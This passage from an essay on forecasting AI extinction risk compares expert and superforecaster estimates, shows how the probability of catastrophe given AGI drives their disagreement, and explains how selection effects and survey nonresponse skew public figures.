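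The institute also compared the 2025 and 2026 answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded in both years. This was sensible because a change in a group's membership can change its average, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, superforecasters' forecasts rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20, which halved the gap between the two groups.

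### From capabilities to catastrophe

Most of the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% has little to do with AI progress, so the experts' more accurate forecasts of progress are only a weak reason to trust their figure more. Suppose a superforecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 and thinks AI could cause extinction only if AGI arrives. Their total of 0.38% then implies a 0.48% chance of extinction given AGI, so becoming certain that AGI was coming would raise the total only to 0.48%. To reach 3%, they would also have to think AGI was much more likely to cause extinction.

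Earlier arrival could also raise that second probability, since it leaves less time for safety work. Someone who was badly wrong about the speed of AI progress should therefore reconsider the danger, but how much they should revise their estimate depends on arguments about control and institutions that no benchmark has tested.

Forecasts of AI's social effects have also fared differently from forecasts of its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still correctly judge how slowly the economy will respond. It is unclear whether a catastrophe would be similarly slow, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt the technology.

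The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI and the participants were too similar in accuracy to distinguish easily. But no study seems to have found that people who forecast AI capabilities well also forecast catastrophe well. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030.

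The difficulty remains even with better forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. Human extinction is among the least traditional questions, so a strong record on traditional ones may not carry over to it.

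### Who gets heard

The eleven scientists are not a representative sample. They are well known partly because they hold strong views and express them well, and a computer scientist with a mild opinion about extinction has little reason to publish it. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 80 put it at 1%. Their average is 4.8%. If half of the worried researchers speak in public but only a tenth of the others do, the average among those who speak is 11.6%. If the less worried researchers were more likely to speak, the public average would be too low instead.

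An event at Harvard shows how large selection effects can be. Before it began, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend a talk on AI risk are already worried about it.

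Journalists filter expert opinion further, because extreme figures make better stories. Field introduces the disagreement by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it near zero. In the 2023 survey, only one researcher in ten gave outcomes as bad as extinction a chance of 25% or more.

Refusals to give a probability also distort the picture. Of the eleven, only Marcus and Aaronson have given a figure for their own expectations, about 3% and 2%, and they were describing different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing such a number. An average of the two would also leave out Russell, who is alarmed, and Jordan, who dismisses the risk.

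Surveys are less skewed than press interviews by who is willing to discuss extinction, because nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey answered a question about it, including people who might have refused a journalist. But the survey still lacks the views of the 85% of invited people who never replied.
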